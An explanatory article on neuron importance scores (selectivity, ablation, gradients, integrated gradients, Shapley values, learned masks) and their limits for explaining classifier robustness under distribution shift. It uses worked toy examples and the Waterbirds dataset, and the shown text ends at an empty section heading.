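# Reliability of single-neuron importance scores for explaining robustness under distribution shift

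## Neurons, importance scores and robustness: the background

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing units, its neurons, arranged in layers. Researchers who want to know what a trained network relies on often give each neuron an importance score, a number that estimates how much the neuron matters to the network's output. Some then use the top-scoring neurons to explain how the network behaves on unfamiliar data. A typical claim is "these twenty channels make this classifier robust to a change of background". A channel is the kind of neuron that image networks have, and a classifier is robust if its accuracy holds up when the images change.

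Suppose the classifier sorts photographs of birds. A researcher scores every channel, switches off the top twenty and tests the network again on birds in front of unusual backgrounds. Accuracy drops, and the researcher concludes that those twenty channels made the classifier robust. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of claim about failure, tracing a bird classifier's errors on rare combinations of bird and background to a small set of "critical neurons".

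The inference needs four premises:

1. The score tracks what the network uses.
2. A single neuron is the right unit to score.
3. Switching the neurons off was a fair test of what they do.
4. The effect concerns robustness and not accuracy in general.

Any of them can be false while the others hold. If the researcher ranked channels by average activation, a channel that is strongly active on every image would rank near the top even if the next layer multiplied it by zero. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) calls the trust people place in such rankings the "selector-faithfulness assumption", and points out that its failure goes unnoticed because the usual checks on a finished model do not reveal a bad ranking.

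The choice of unit is easier to overlook. For example, one channel might respond to brightness plus the presence of water, and another to brightness alone. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the network has a clean signal for water. Scoring the channels one at a time misses this signal because it depends on both of them.

Some channels have nearly the same value, say 5, on every image, and later layers adjust to that constant during training. Removing such a channel by setting it to 0 may therefore severely degrade the output, even though the channel doesn't help distinguish one image from another.

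Finally, suppose that switching off the twenty channels lowers accuracy by ten points on both ordinary backgrounds (from 95% to 85%) and unusual ones (from 75% to 65%). These channels help the network recognise birds, but there is no evidence yet that they have anything to do with backgrounds. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make the same distinction between accuracy and robustness when they compare whole models, because a model can do better on changed images simply by being better at the task.

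### What counts as a neuron

A convolutional network, long the standard design for image classification, slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum at every position, so one filter produces a whole grid of numbers. That grid is a channel. In a common form of the layer, the value of channel $k$ at position $p$ is

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} W_{k,c,\delta}\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big),$$

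where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below, $\delta$ runs over the positions that the filter covers (nine for a three-by-three filter), and $W$ and $b$ are weights that the network learned. The weights do not depend on $p$. The filter looks for the same pattern everywhere, which is why people count the whole grid as one neuron. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid computes 100,352 numbers but has 512 neurons.

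A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers then process each token's vector separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons.

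In older transformers, a hidden unit took one weighted sum of the vector and passed it through a simple function. Most current models use gated units instead; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among those with the most common variety, SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three weight vectors. Two of them determine its activation,

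$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the token's vector after rescaling. The layer then adds $a$ times the third vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream. If the gate product is 2 and the input product is −1.5, the activation is about 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. With an input product of +1.5 it would add the same amount. One neuron can thus push the output in opposite directions on different inputs, and an average over many inputs can hide both effects.

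A feed-forward neuron works on one token at a time, so it cannot compare tokens. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a paper on how language models refuse harmful requests, concludes from this that such neurons cannot detect which word of a prompt is harmful. They can only transform a signal already in the residual stream.

Papers define "neuron" differently. You and colleagues use it to mean a channel in their tracing experiments. *Tripwire* (2026), another study of refusal, counts each row of the gate matrix and each row of the input matrix (usually called the "up" matrix) as a separate neuron, so a single gated unit contributes two. Eswar and colleagues mean a row of any weight matrix in a transformer block, including attention, and they state that they do not mean an activation unit. Pruning methods may score even smaller units. Wanda, one of the scores that Eswar and colleagues adapt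 to rows, originally scored each weight individually.

The difference is large in practice. Take a gated feed-forward layer with token vectors of length 1,000 and 4,000 hidden units:

| What "neuron" means | Number in this layer | The top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit (Gerstner and Schütze) | 4,000 | 40 |
| Row of the gate or up matrix (*Tripwire*) | 8,000 | 80 |
| Row of the gate, up or output matrix (Eswar and colleagues) | 9,000 | 90 |
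| Single weight | 12,000,000 | 120,000 |

"The top 1% of neurons" may also refer to different kinds of units in different papers, so zeroing them can change the networks in quite different ways. Without bias terms, zeroing either a gate row or the matching up row makes the whole product zero, so a ranking that lists the two rows separately lists the same removal twice. Zeroing a row of the output matrix removes no hidden unit, because that row combines contributions from all 4,000 hidden units into one coordinate of the residual stream.

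### Ablation

Ablating a neuron means removing its contribution and running the network again. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers study what a brain region does by looking at the effects of damage to it. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, reason that the more important a neuron is, the more harm deleting it should do. They add that artificial networks allow a precision that experiments on brains cannot reach.

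An experimenter who removes a neuron still has to supply a value for its activation, because the next layer uses that value in its calculation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, name three common choices: zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. The last is resample ablation, though Cirillo and colleagues call it interchange ablation. The experimenter can also overwrite the weights instead of the activation, as Eswar and colleagues do when they set a row and its bias to zero. Anyone can then load and run the altered network as an ordinary model file.

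Whether a neuron matters for a given input can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" whenever $3h_1 + h_2 - 4$ is positive, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are neuron activations, and a photograph gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$. The total is 1, so the classifier answers "waterbird". Replacing $h_1$ with zero lowers the total to −2 and changes the answer. Replacing it with its dataset average, say 0.8, lowers the total to 0.4 and leaves the answer unchanged.

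Researchers use importance scores because testing every neuron directly takes too much computation. Ablating each channel once in a network with 20,000 channels requires 20,000 altered runs over the test images. There are about 200 million pairs of channels, and testing all possible groups of twenty is infeasible. Many scores need only a few passes through the network, because they estimate a neuron's importance from its weights, its activations or the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's value changes).

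### Kinds of shift

A network is robust to distribution shift if it keeps its performance when the test data differ from the training data. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on clear, sunny photographs that then has to work in the rain. The word "robust" covers several problems that have little in common, so a claim about twenty channels is incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

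Natural corruptions are damage to an image caused by ordinary conditions, such as noise from low light or blur from a moving camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Newer benchmarks such as *CNS-Bench* (2025) grade shifts like snow or a cartoon style on a continuous scale.

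Adversarial perturbations are changes computed to make a network fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started from a correctly classified photograph and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. In their best-known illustration, a network labels slightly altered photographs "ostrich", though they look unchanged to a human eye. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast corruption robustness, measured as average performance over common kinds of damage, with adversarial robustness, measured as performance under the worst small change.

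In a natural shift, the new images come from a different source and are unmodified. Taori and colleagues restrict the term to such datasets and count both corruptions and adversarial examples as synthetic, so a "natural corruption" is not a natural shift by their definition. The move from ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch is a good example of a natural shift. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, assembled 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, by searching the web for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removing the wrong results by hand. Where a class had too few sketches, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the collection contains some modified images. The classes are the same as in ImageNet, but colour and most texture are gone.

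In a subgroup shift, the kinds of picture stay the same but their proportions change. Wang and colleagues note that photographs tend to show sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it helps to predict the animal but doesn't determine which animal it is. A classifier that relies on it does well as long as the usual pairing holds, but fails on a tortoise in the water. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a text dataset, where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can score well by looking for those words and ignoring the meaning.

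### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues also built the dataset that many studies of spurious features use. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background and 5% on the other, so there are four groups of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group, and *ExMap* (2024) lists all four counts.

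| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

The two mismatched groups are the minority groups. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so a single image changes training accuracy on that group by 1.8 percentage points. When a study reports that removing a neuron changed this accuracy, the change may reflect only a few images.

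*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists another 1,199 images for validation and 5,794 for testing. In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, so that the test set has enough mismatched birds for a stable estimate of accuracy on them. But they weight the groups by their training shares when they report average test accuracy, so a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would score 98.8%. This is why researchers commonly report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

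*AIM* (2025) describes a stricter version, "Waterbirds 100%", which has no mismatched birds in training. The mechanism that You and colleagues propose, in which a network memorises the few mismatched training images, is therefore possible in the 95% version but not in the 100% version.

### Why people want answers about neurons

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) observe in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that brittleness under shift still keeps networks out of real use. With a short list of the neurons responsible, an engineer could repair a model by editing only those neurons, without new training data. Pruning shrinks a network by deleting parts it can do without, so it needs a list of unimportant neurons instead. Auditors would want to know whether a network "cheats" by memorising its training images before anyone relies on it, and Morcos and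 Barrett hoped that deleting neurons would help to show this.

These uses do not all need the same evidence. Pruning requires only that the low-scoring neurons be dispensable. A repair requires a sufficient set of neurons, meaning that changing those neurons alone produces the desired change in behaviour, even if another set would have worked equally well. Eswar and colleagues test whether a set is sufficient and whether random rows at the same depths fail to have the same effect. They leave open whether the set is necessary, that is, whether the behaviour would fail without it.

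An auditor who approves a bird classifier because an engineer has removed its twenty "background channels" needs to know that no other channels also carry the background. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift among the limitations of mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for causes inside networks. An audit done on familiar images may therefore not hold for the unfamiliar images that prompted it.

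## Kinds of importance score and what each one measures

Two researchers can correctly score the same neurons in the same network and still disagree about which ones matter most, because "importance" has several definitions and their formulas measure different things.

A network with four neurons in its last hidden layer is enough to show this. Suppose it computes its evidence for "waterbird" as

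$$F = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2) + 0.1\,h_3 + 0\cdot h_4 .$$

On one photograph all four activations are 1, so $F = 1.1$. Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are redundant, since either one alone brings the first term to its cap of 1. Neuron $h_3$ adds 0.1. Neuron $h_4$ is active on waterbirds and inactive on landbirds, but the output layer multiplies it by zero. Some scores need a baseline, a value that represents the neuron's absence. The baseline here is 0 unless stated otherwise.

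### Scores from activations or weights alone

Class selectivity measures how unevenly a neuron responds to the classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the formula from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. For a channel, they first average over the positions of the grid. A neuron with the same mean on every class gets 0, and a neuron that responds to a single class gets 1. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a neuron that never activates does not cause a division by zero.

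Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ average 1 on waterbirds and 0.25 on landbirds, while $h_3$ averages 1 on both. The selectivities of $h_1$ to $h_4$ are then 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 1. $h_4$ ranks first because it separates the classes perfectly, even though it is the only neuron that cannot affect the output. The formula does not account for later layers.

Both papers also point out that a neuron with a little information about many classes gets a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which does detect such neurons. But mutual information between activation and class also ignores the later layers, so it would rate $h_4$ highly too.

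Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, prove a general version of this point for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. For such a network to treat two groups of inputs as distinct features, the groups' activations must be separable at some layer. Separability is not enough, because a later layer with zero weights or a large negative bias can map both groups to the same output. Walker and colleagues therefore count something as a feature of the network only if the network extracts it and it influences later layers, and activation statistics can establish only that it is extracted.

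Mean activation, $\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} h_i(x)$ over a dataset $D$, is simpler still. With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, the four neurons score 0.625, 0.625, 1 and 0.5, so $h_3$ ranks first. This score measures how active a neuron is but not the direction of its effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, note that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, even when the neuron lowers the output.

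Weight magnitude leaves out the activations instead. A common version takes the absolute value of a neuron's outgoing weight, or the length of its outgoing weight vector if it has several weights. In the example, the weights are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. The score correctly ranks $h_4$ last, but the neuron with the largest weight would rank first even if it never activated.

Large weights can also be a side effect of a network's limited width. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy network that maps 128 inputs to 128 outputs through only 16 dimensions. This bottleneck creates "interference weights", which connect inputs and outputs that are unrelated in the task. Ranking the connections by size separated the useful ones from the interference much less well than ranking them by scores that took the output into account.

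### Single ablation and gradient times activation

The most direct score is the change in output when an experimenter replaces one activation with its baseline $b_i$ and leaves the others alone:

$$\Delta_i = F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_i \leftarrow b_i).$$

Removing $h_1$ leaves $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so the output stays at 1.1 and $\Delta_1 = 0$. The same calculation gives $\Delta_2 = 0$. Removing $h_3$ lowers the output by 0.1, and removing $h_4$ does not change it.

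Each neuron needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient. The score known as gradient times activation is

$$(h_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i},$$

which reduces to $h_i\,\partial F/\partial h_i$ when the baseline is zero. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this number for every neuron at once. People who study language models reinvented it under the name "attribution patching", as Arora and colleagues point out. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, take its absolute value, which keeps the size of the effect and discards its direction.

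The estimate is exact when the output changes in a straight line between the two activation values. It can be far off otherwise. Take a neuron $y$ whose only effect on the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$. At $y = 1.01$ the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.01, about a hundred times the true effect of removal. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe this overshoot. (Their printed example places the activation just below 1, where the gradient is actually 0. The overshoot appears just above it.)

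In the four-neuron network, the estimate happens to be exact. The first term is past its cap, so small changes to $h_1$ or $h_2$ have no effect and both gradients are 0. Gradient times activation therefore gives 0, 0, 0.1 and 0, the same as single ablation.

Both scores rank $h_3$ highest. However, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, a drop ten times as large as the one from removing $h_3$. The single-ablation scores are still correct, because they measure the effect of removing one neuron while all the others remain, and in this network that effect is zero for both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

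### Integrated gradients and conductance

A gradient describes the output at one point. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so it also covers the region before the output reached its cap. For input $i$, with $x'$ as the baseline input, the definition is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

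For an image, the baseline is often a black picture, which the path gradually brightens into the photograph.

The same formula works for neurons if the path runs through the activations of a hidden layer. In the example, all four activations rise together from 0 to 1. The first term grows until $h_1$ and $h_2$ each reach 0.5, then stays flat. $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore each have a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each scores 0.5. The four scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and they add up to 1.1, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. A score with this property is called complete.

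Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, keeps the path in the input and measures how much of the attribution flows through a hidden neuron $y$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Along the path, $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes. Summing $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over the inputs therefore gives the rate at which the neuron changes, by the chain rule, and

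$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_{m}\,(y_m - y_{m-1}).$$

In practice, a program brightens the image in $M$ steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adds up the products.

Conductance depends on the order in which neurons switch on along the path. If $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the brightening and $h_2$ does so during the second half, then $h_1$ alone brings the first term to its cap. Conductance therefore assigns 1 to $h_1$ and 0 to $h_2$, although the two neurons are interchangeable in the final formula.

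Language-model researchers often use a shortcut that multiplies each neuron's total change by its average gradient. Here it would give each neuron a score of 0.5. Arora and colleagues call the shortcut "technically mathematically incorrect" but found it seemed to agree strongly with conductance on their benchmark tasks.

An older variant called internal influence averages only the gradient and leaves out the change in activation, so it can get the sign wrong. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this with a neuron whose value is $-x$ and an output equal to that value. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but internal influence is +1, while conductance is −1.

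### The Shapley value of a neuron

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's reward among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the neurons as players and some measure of the network's performance, $V$, as the reward. For a network with $n$ neurons, neuron $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

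where $S$ runs over every set of neurons that excludes $i$, and $V(S)$ is the performance with only the neurons in $S$ intact.

Equivalently, if all neurons start absent and are added back one at a time, the Shapley value of neuron $i$ is how much performance rises when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, adding $h_1$ raises the output by 1 if $h_2$ is still absent and by 0 if $h_2$ is already present. Each case covers half the orders, so $h_1$ scores 0.5. Neuron $h_2$ also scores 0.5, $h_3$ scores 0.1, and $h_4$ scores 0.

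These values match those from integrated gradients, but the two methods can disagree. For an output of $h_1 h_2^2$ with both activations at 1, Shapley values split the credit equally, while integrated gradients gives a third to $h_1$ and two thirds to $h_2$.

Ghorbani and Zou choose this formula because it is the only way to divide up performance that meets three conditions:

- A neuron that never changes performance, whatever other neurons are present, gets 0.
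- Two neurons that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values.
- If the performance measure is a sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its two separate values.

An exact calculation is out of reach for real networks. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels before its output layer, so there are $2^{17216}$ sets of channels to consider. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling:

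1. Put the channels in a random order and remove them one after another, recording the drop in performance each time.
2. Once performance falls below a chosen threshold, treat the network as dead and count the remaining drops as zero.
3. Keep a running average for each channel, with upper and lower confidence bounds.
4. In the next round, sample only the channels whose bounds still straddle the value in $k$-th place, where $k$ is the number of top channels wanted.
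5. Stop when no such channels remain.

Steps 3 to 5 borrow from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines with few pulls. In a smaller network with 2,976 channels, plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per channel, while the bandit version took fewer than 10,000 for most channels. The bandit version saves samples by not measuring the unimportant channels precisely, so it is better suited to finding the top hundred channels than to ranking the rest.

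### Learned masks and Matryoshka Attribution

A mask assigns each neuron a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the neuron and 0 removes it. Instead of computing importance from a fixed formula, mask methods search for a small set of neurons that preserves the network's behaviour. In its basic form, the search solves

$$\min_m\; L\big(F(h),\, F(m\odot h)\big)\quad\text{with at most } \kappa \text{ neurons kept},$$

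where $L$ measures the difference between the original and the masked output.

A set of neurons can satisfy this objective even if the intact network used a different set. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer and can switch on a neuron that was silent before. Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm to exploit this by deleting only active neurons, one at a time. When it had cut an image classifier down to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of those left had been silent in the original network. With a baseline of zero, gradient times activation and integrated gradients on a layer always give a silent neuron a score of 0. A mask can select silent neurons, so it identifies neurons that can produce the output but may not have done so in the intact network.

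Earlier mask methods penalized keeping too many neurons. The penalty needed careful tuning, and each run produced a mask of only one size. Matryoshka Attribution (Arora et al., 2026) learns one ranking that covers every mask size. It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of methods for finding the parts of a language model that matter for a task.

The method uses pairs of inputs. The base input has the answer that the model should keep, and the source input is a similar text with a different answer. When attributing to feed-forward neurons, Arora and colleagues score each neuron separately at each token, so their unit is smaller than a hidden unit. Training goes as follows:

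1. Give every neuron a score $s_i$ of 0.
2. Draw a pair of inputs and a random budget $k$ between 1 and $n-1$.
3. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model on the base input, replacing each neuron's output with $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $(1-\alpha_i)$ times its value on the source input.
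5. Measure how well the model still gives the base answer, and use the gradient of that loss to adjust the scores.
6. Repeat from step 2, usually for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Suppose four neurons have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. With a budget of 2, the mask values are about 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. With a budget of 1, they are about 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. Every value falls as the budget shrinks, but the order stays the same, so each smaller set of neurons is contained in the larger ones.

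The method is closer to integrated gradients than it looks. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path most heavily, minus the mean over all neurons. For the four-neuron network, this makes the scores proportional to 0.225, 0.225, −0.175 and −0.275, which are the earlier values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 minus their mean of 0.275.

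Further training can produce a different ranking. The goal is a ranking whose top $k$ neurons preserve the output for every $k$. The best first choice is $h_1$ or $h_2$, which gives an output of 1. The best second choice is $h_3$, which raises the output to 1.1, because the other member of the pair would add nothing. The ideal ranking is therefore $h_1, h_3, h_2, h_4$, or the same with $h_1$ and $h_2$ exchanged. Training on this symmetric network would leave $h_1$ and $h_2$ tied, since their updates are identical, but real data would supply small differences that break the tie. Reading the resulting ranking as a list of individual effects would lead to the wrong conclusion that $h_1$ and $h_2$ play different roles.

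| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Difference in response between classes |
| Mean activation | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | Typical activity |
| Weight magnitude | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Strength of the outgoing connection |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Estimated effect of removing this neuron alone |
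| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Actual effect of removing this neuron alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Share of the output built up along a path |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Average effect over all orders of adding neurons |
| Matryoshka Attribution (ideal rank) | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | Best order in which to keep neurons |

An engineer who wants to delete a single neuron should use the single-ablation row, and can safely delete either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone. Deleting both because each scores zero would remove most of the output. No row gives the effect of removing the pair, which is 1, and measuring it requires an experiment that removes both.

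### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are again 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for the simpler network $G = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.1h_3$. But in $G$, lowering $h_1$ slightly lowers the output, and removing $h_1$ lowers it by 0.5, whereas neither change had any effect in the original network. These scores therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though they respond differently to the same changes.

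Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. For a model $f$, an example $x$ and a distribution of baselines $\mu$, completeness means that the attributions $\Phi_j$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which applies Shapley values to input features.

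The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls, and must choose between them from the attributions alone. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of a correct choice when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

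$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the model at all.

This requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the small interval, and the baseline distribution must put some probability on those values. A black baseline image easily meets this condition because its pixel values are usually far from the photograph's. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the example and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly for them.

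The proof constructs a model with whatever behaviour the user is asking about near $x$, then changes its output far from $x$ until the attribution reaches any chosen value. A model that rises near $x$ can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls. This is possible because completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the change the user cares about.

The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not show that these scores are useless on a typical network. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for the simple family of models $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from that of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The plain gradient avoids the problem for small enough changes because it depends only on the model's behaviour at $x$. For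 larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the feature altered, which for a neuron means intervening on it.

The theorem is stated for input features, but it also applies to integrated gradients on a hidden layer if the activations are treated as features and the later layers as the model. It fits Neuron Shapley less directly, because Neuron Shapley treats each neuron as either present or absent, while the theorem assumes a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few. The comparison of $F$ and $G$ shows that the same ambiguity can still arise for Neuron Shapley.

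Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution. First, the method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no fixed meaning. If the method runs on a single neuron, the budget alone determines the mask and the score stays at 0, so linearity would force every score to be 0. The second reason, which they consider more substantial, is that Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that optimise the user's task directly. Matryoshka Attribution does this by letting the user choose the loss.

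Both points are correct, but a method outside the theorem can still fail. The training optimises the network's behaviour when the top $k$ neurons are kept, on the kinds of input in the training pairs. This does not establish whether one particular neuron affects the output, or whether the same neurons matter on unfamiliar images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features across several models can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees. For example, if neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are collinear, one training run might produce a network that relies mostly on $h_1$, and another a network that relies mostly on $h_2$. A ranking that is faithful to each network has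 to change between them, so it is not stable.

### Choices hidden in every score

After choosing a formula, a researcher still has to make decisions that can change how the neurons rank. Papers often mention these decisions only in the methods section.

The choice of baseline affects the scores most in the four-neuron example. If the researcher replaces absent neurons with 0.8, a plausible average activation, instead of 0, the path for integrated gradients starts at $h_1 + h_2 = 1.6$, which is beyond the cap. The scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ then fall from 0.5 to 0, and $h_3$ becomes the most important neuron with a score of 0.02. Shapley values change in the same way.

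Published studies differ on which baseline activation to use. Ghorbani and Zou write of "zeroing out" channels but set each one to its mean output over a set of validation images, so that the next layer's inputs keep their usual average. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, and used zero. Shrikumar and colleagues used the neuron's activation on a black image, which need not be zero.

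When the baseline is another input, as in Matryoshka Attribution, a neuron's score reflects only what differs between the two inputs. Suppose a researcher compares photographs of a waterbird and a landbird, both with a lake in the background. A neuron that detects water has the same activation on both, so swapping one value for the other changes nothing, and its score is zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

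A neuron's importance also depends on the quantity being explained. If the classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever $F$ exceeds 0.5, removing $h_3$ lowers the evidence from 1.1 to 1.0 but does not change the prediction. The neuron's importance is therefore 0.1 for the evidence and 0 for accuracy on this photograph. Shrikumar and colleagues also subtract each neuron's mean contribution over all classes, because evidence that raises every class equally does not affect which class the network predicts.

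To explain robustness, the target has to involve the shifted data. It could be, for example, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to unusual backgrounds. A neuron's contribution to this drop is easy to obtain in principle with Shapley values. By the third condition above, it equals the neuron's value for accuracy on ordinary backgrounds minus its value for accuracy on unusual ones.

Mask methods can be trained in two directions, either keeping the top-ranked neurons or replacing them. Matryoshka Attribution normally keeps the top $k$ neurons and replaces the rest, but Arora and colleagues also tried replacing the top $k$ and training for the source answer. In the four-neuron example, this changes the ideal ranking from $h_1, h_3, h_2, h_4$ to $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, because removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ destroys the output fastest. In their experiments, each version did better on the test that matched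 its direction.

Every score that averages over examples depends on the dataset. For example, a channel in a Waterbirds classifier might detect only the background, with an activation of 1 on water and 0 on land. In the training set, 95% of birds appear on the matching background, so the channel's mean activation is 0.95 on waterbirds and 0.05 on landbirds, and its class selectivity is 0.90. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so both means are 0.5 and the selectivity is 0.

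## Whether scores predict what happens when neurons are removed

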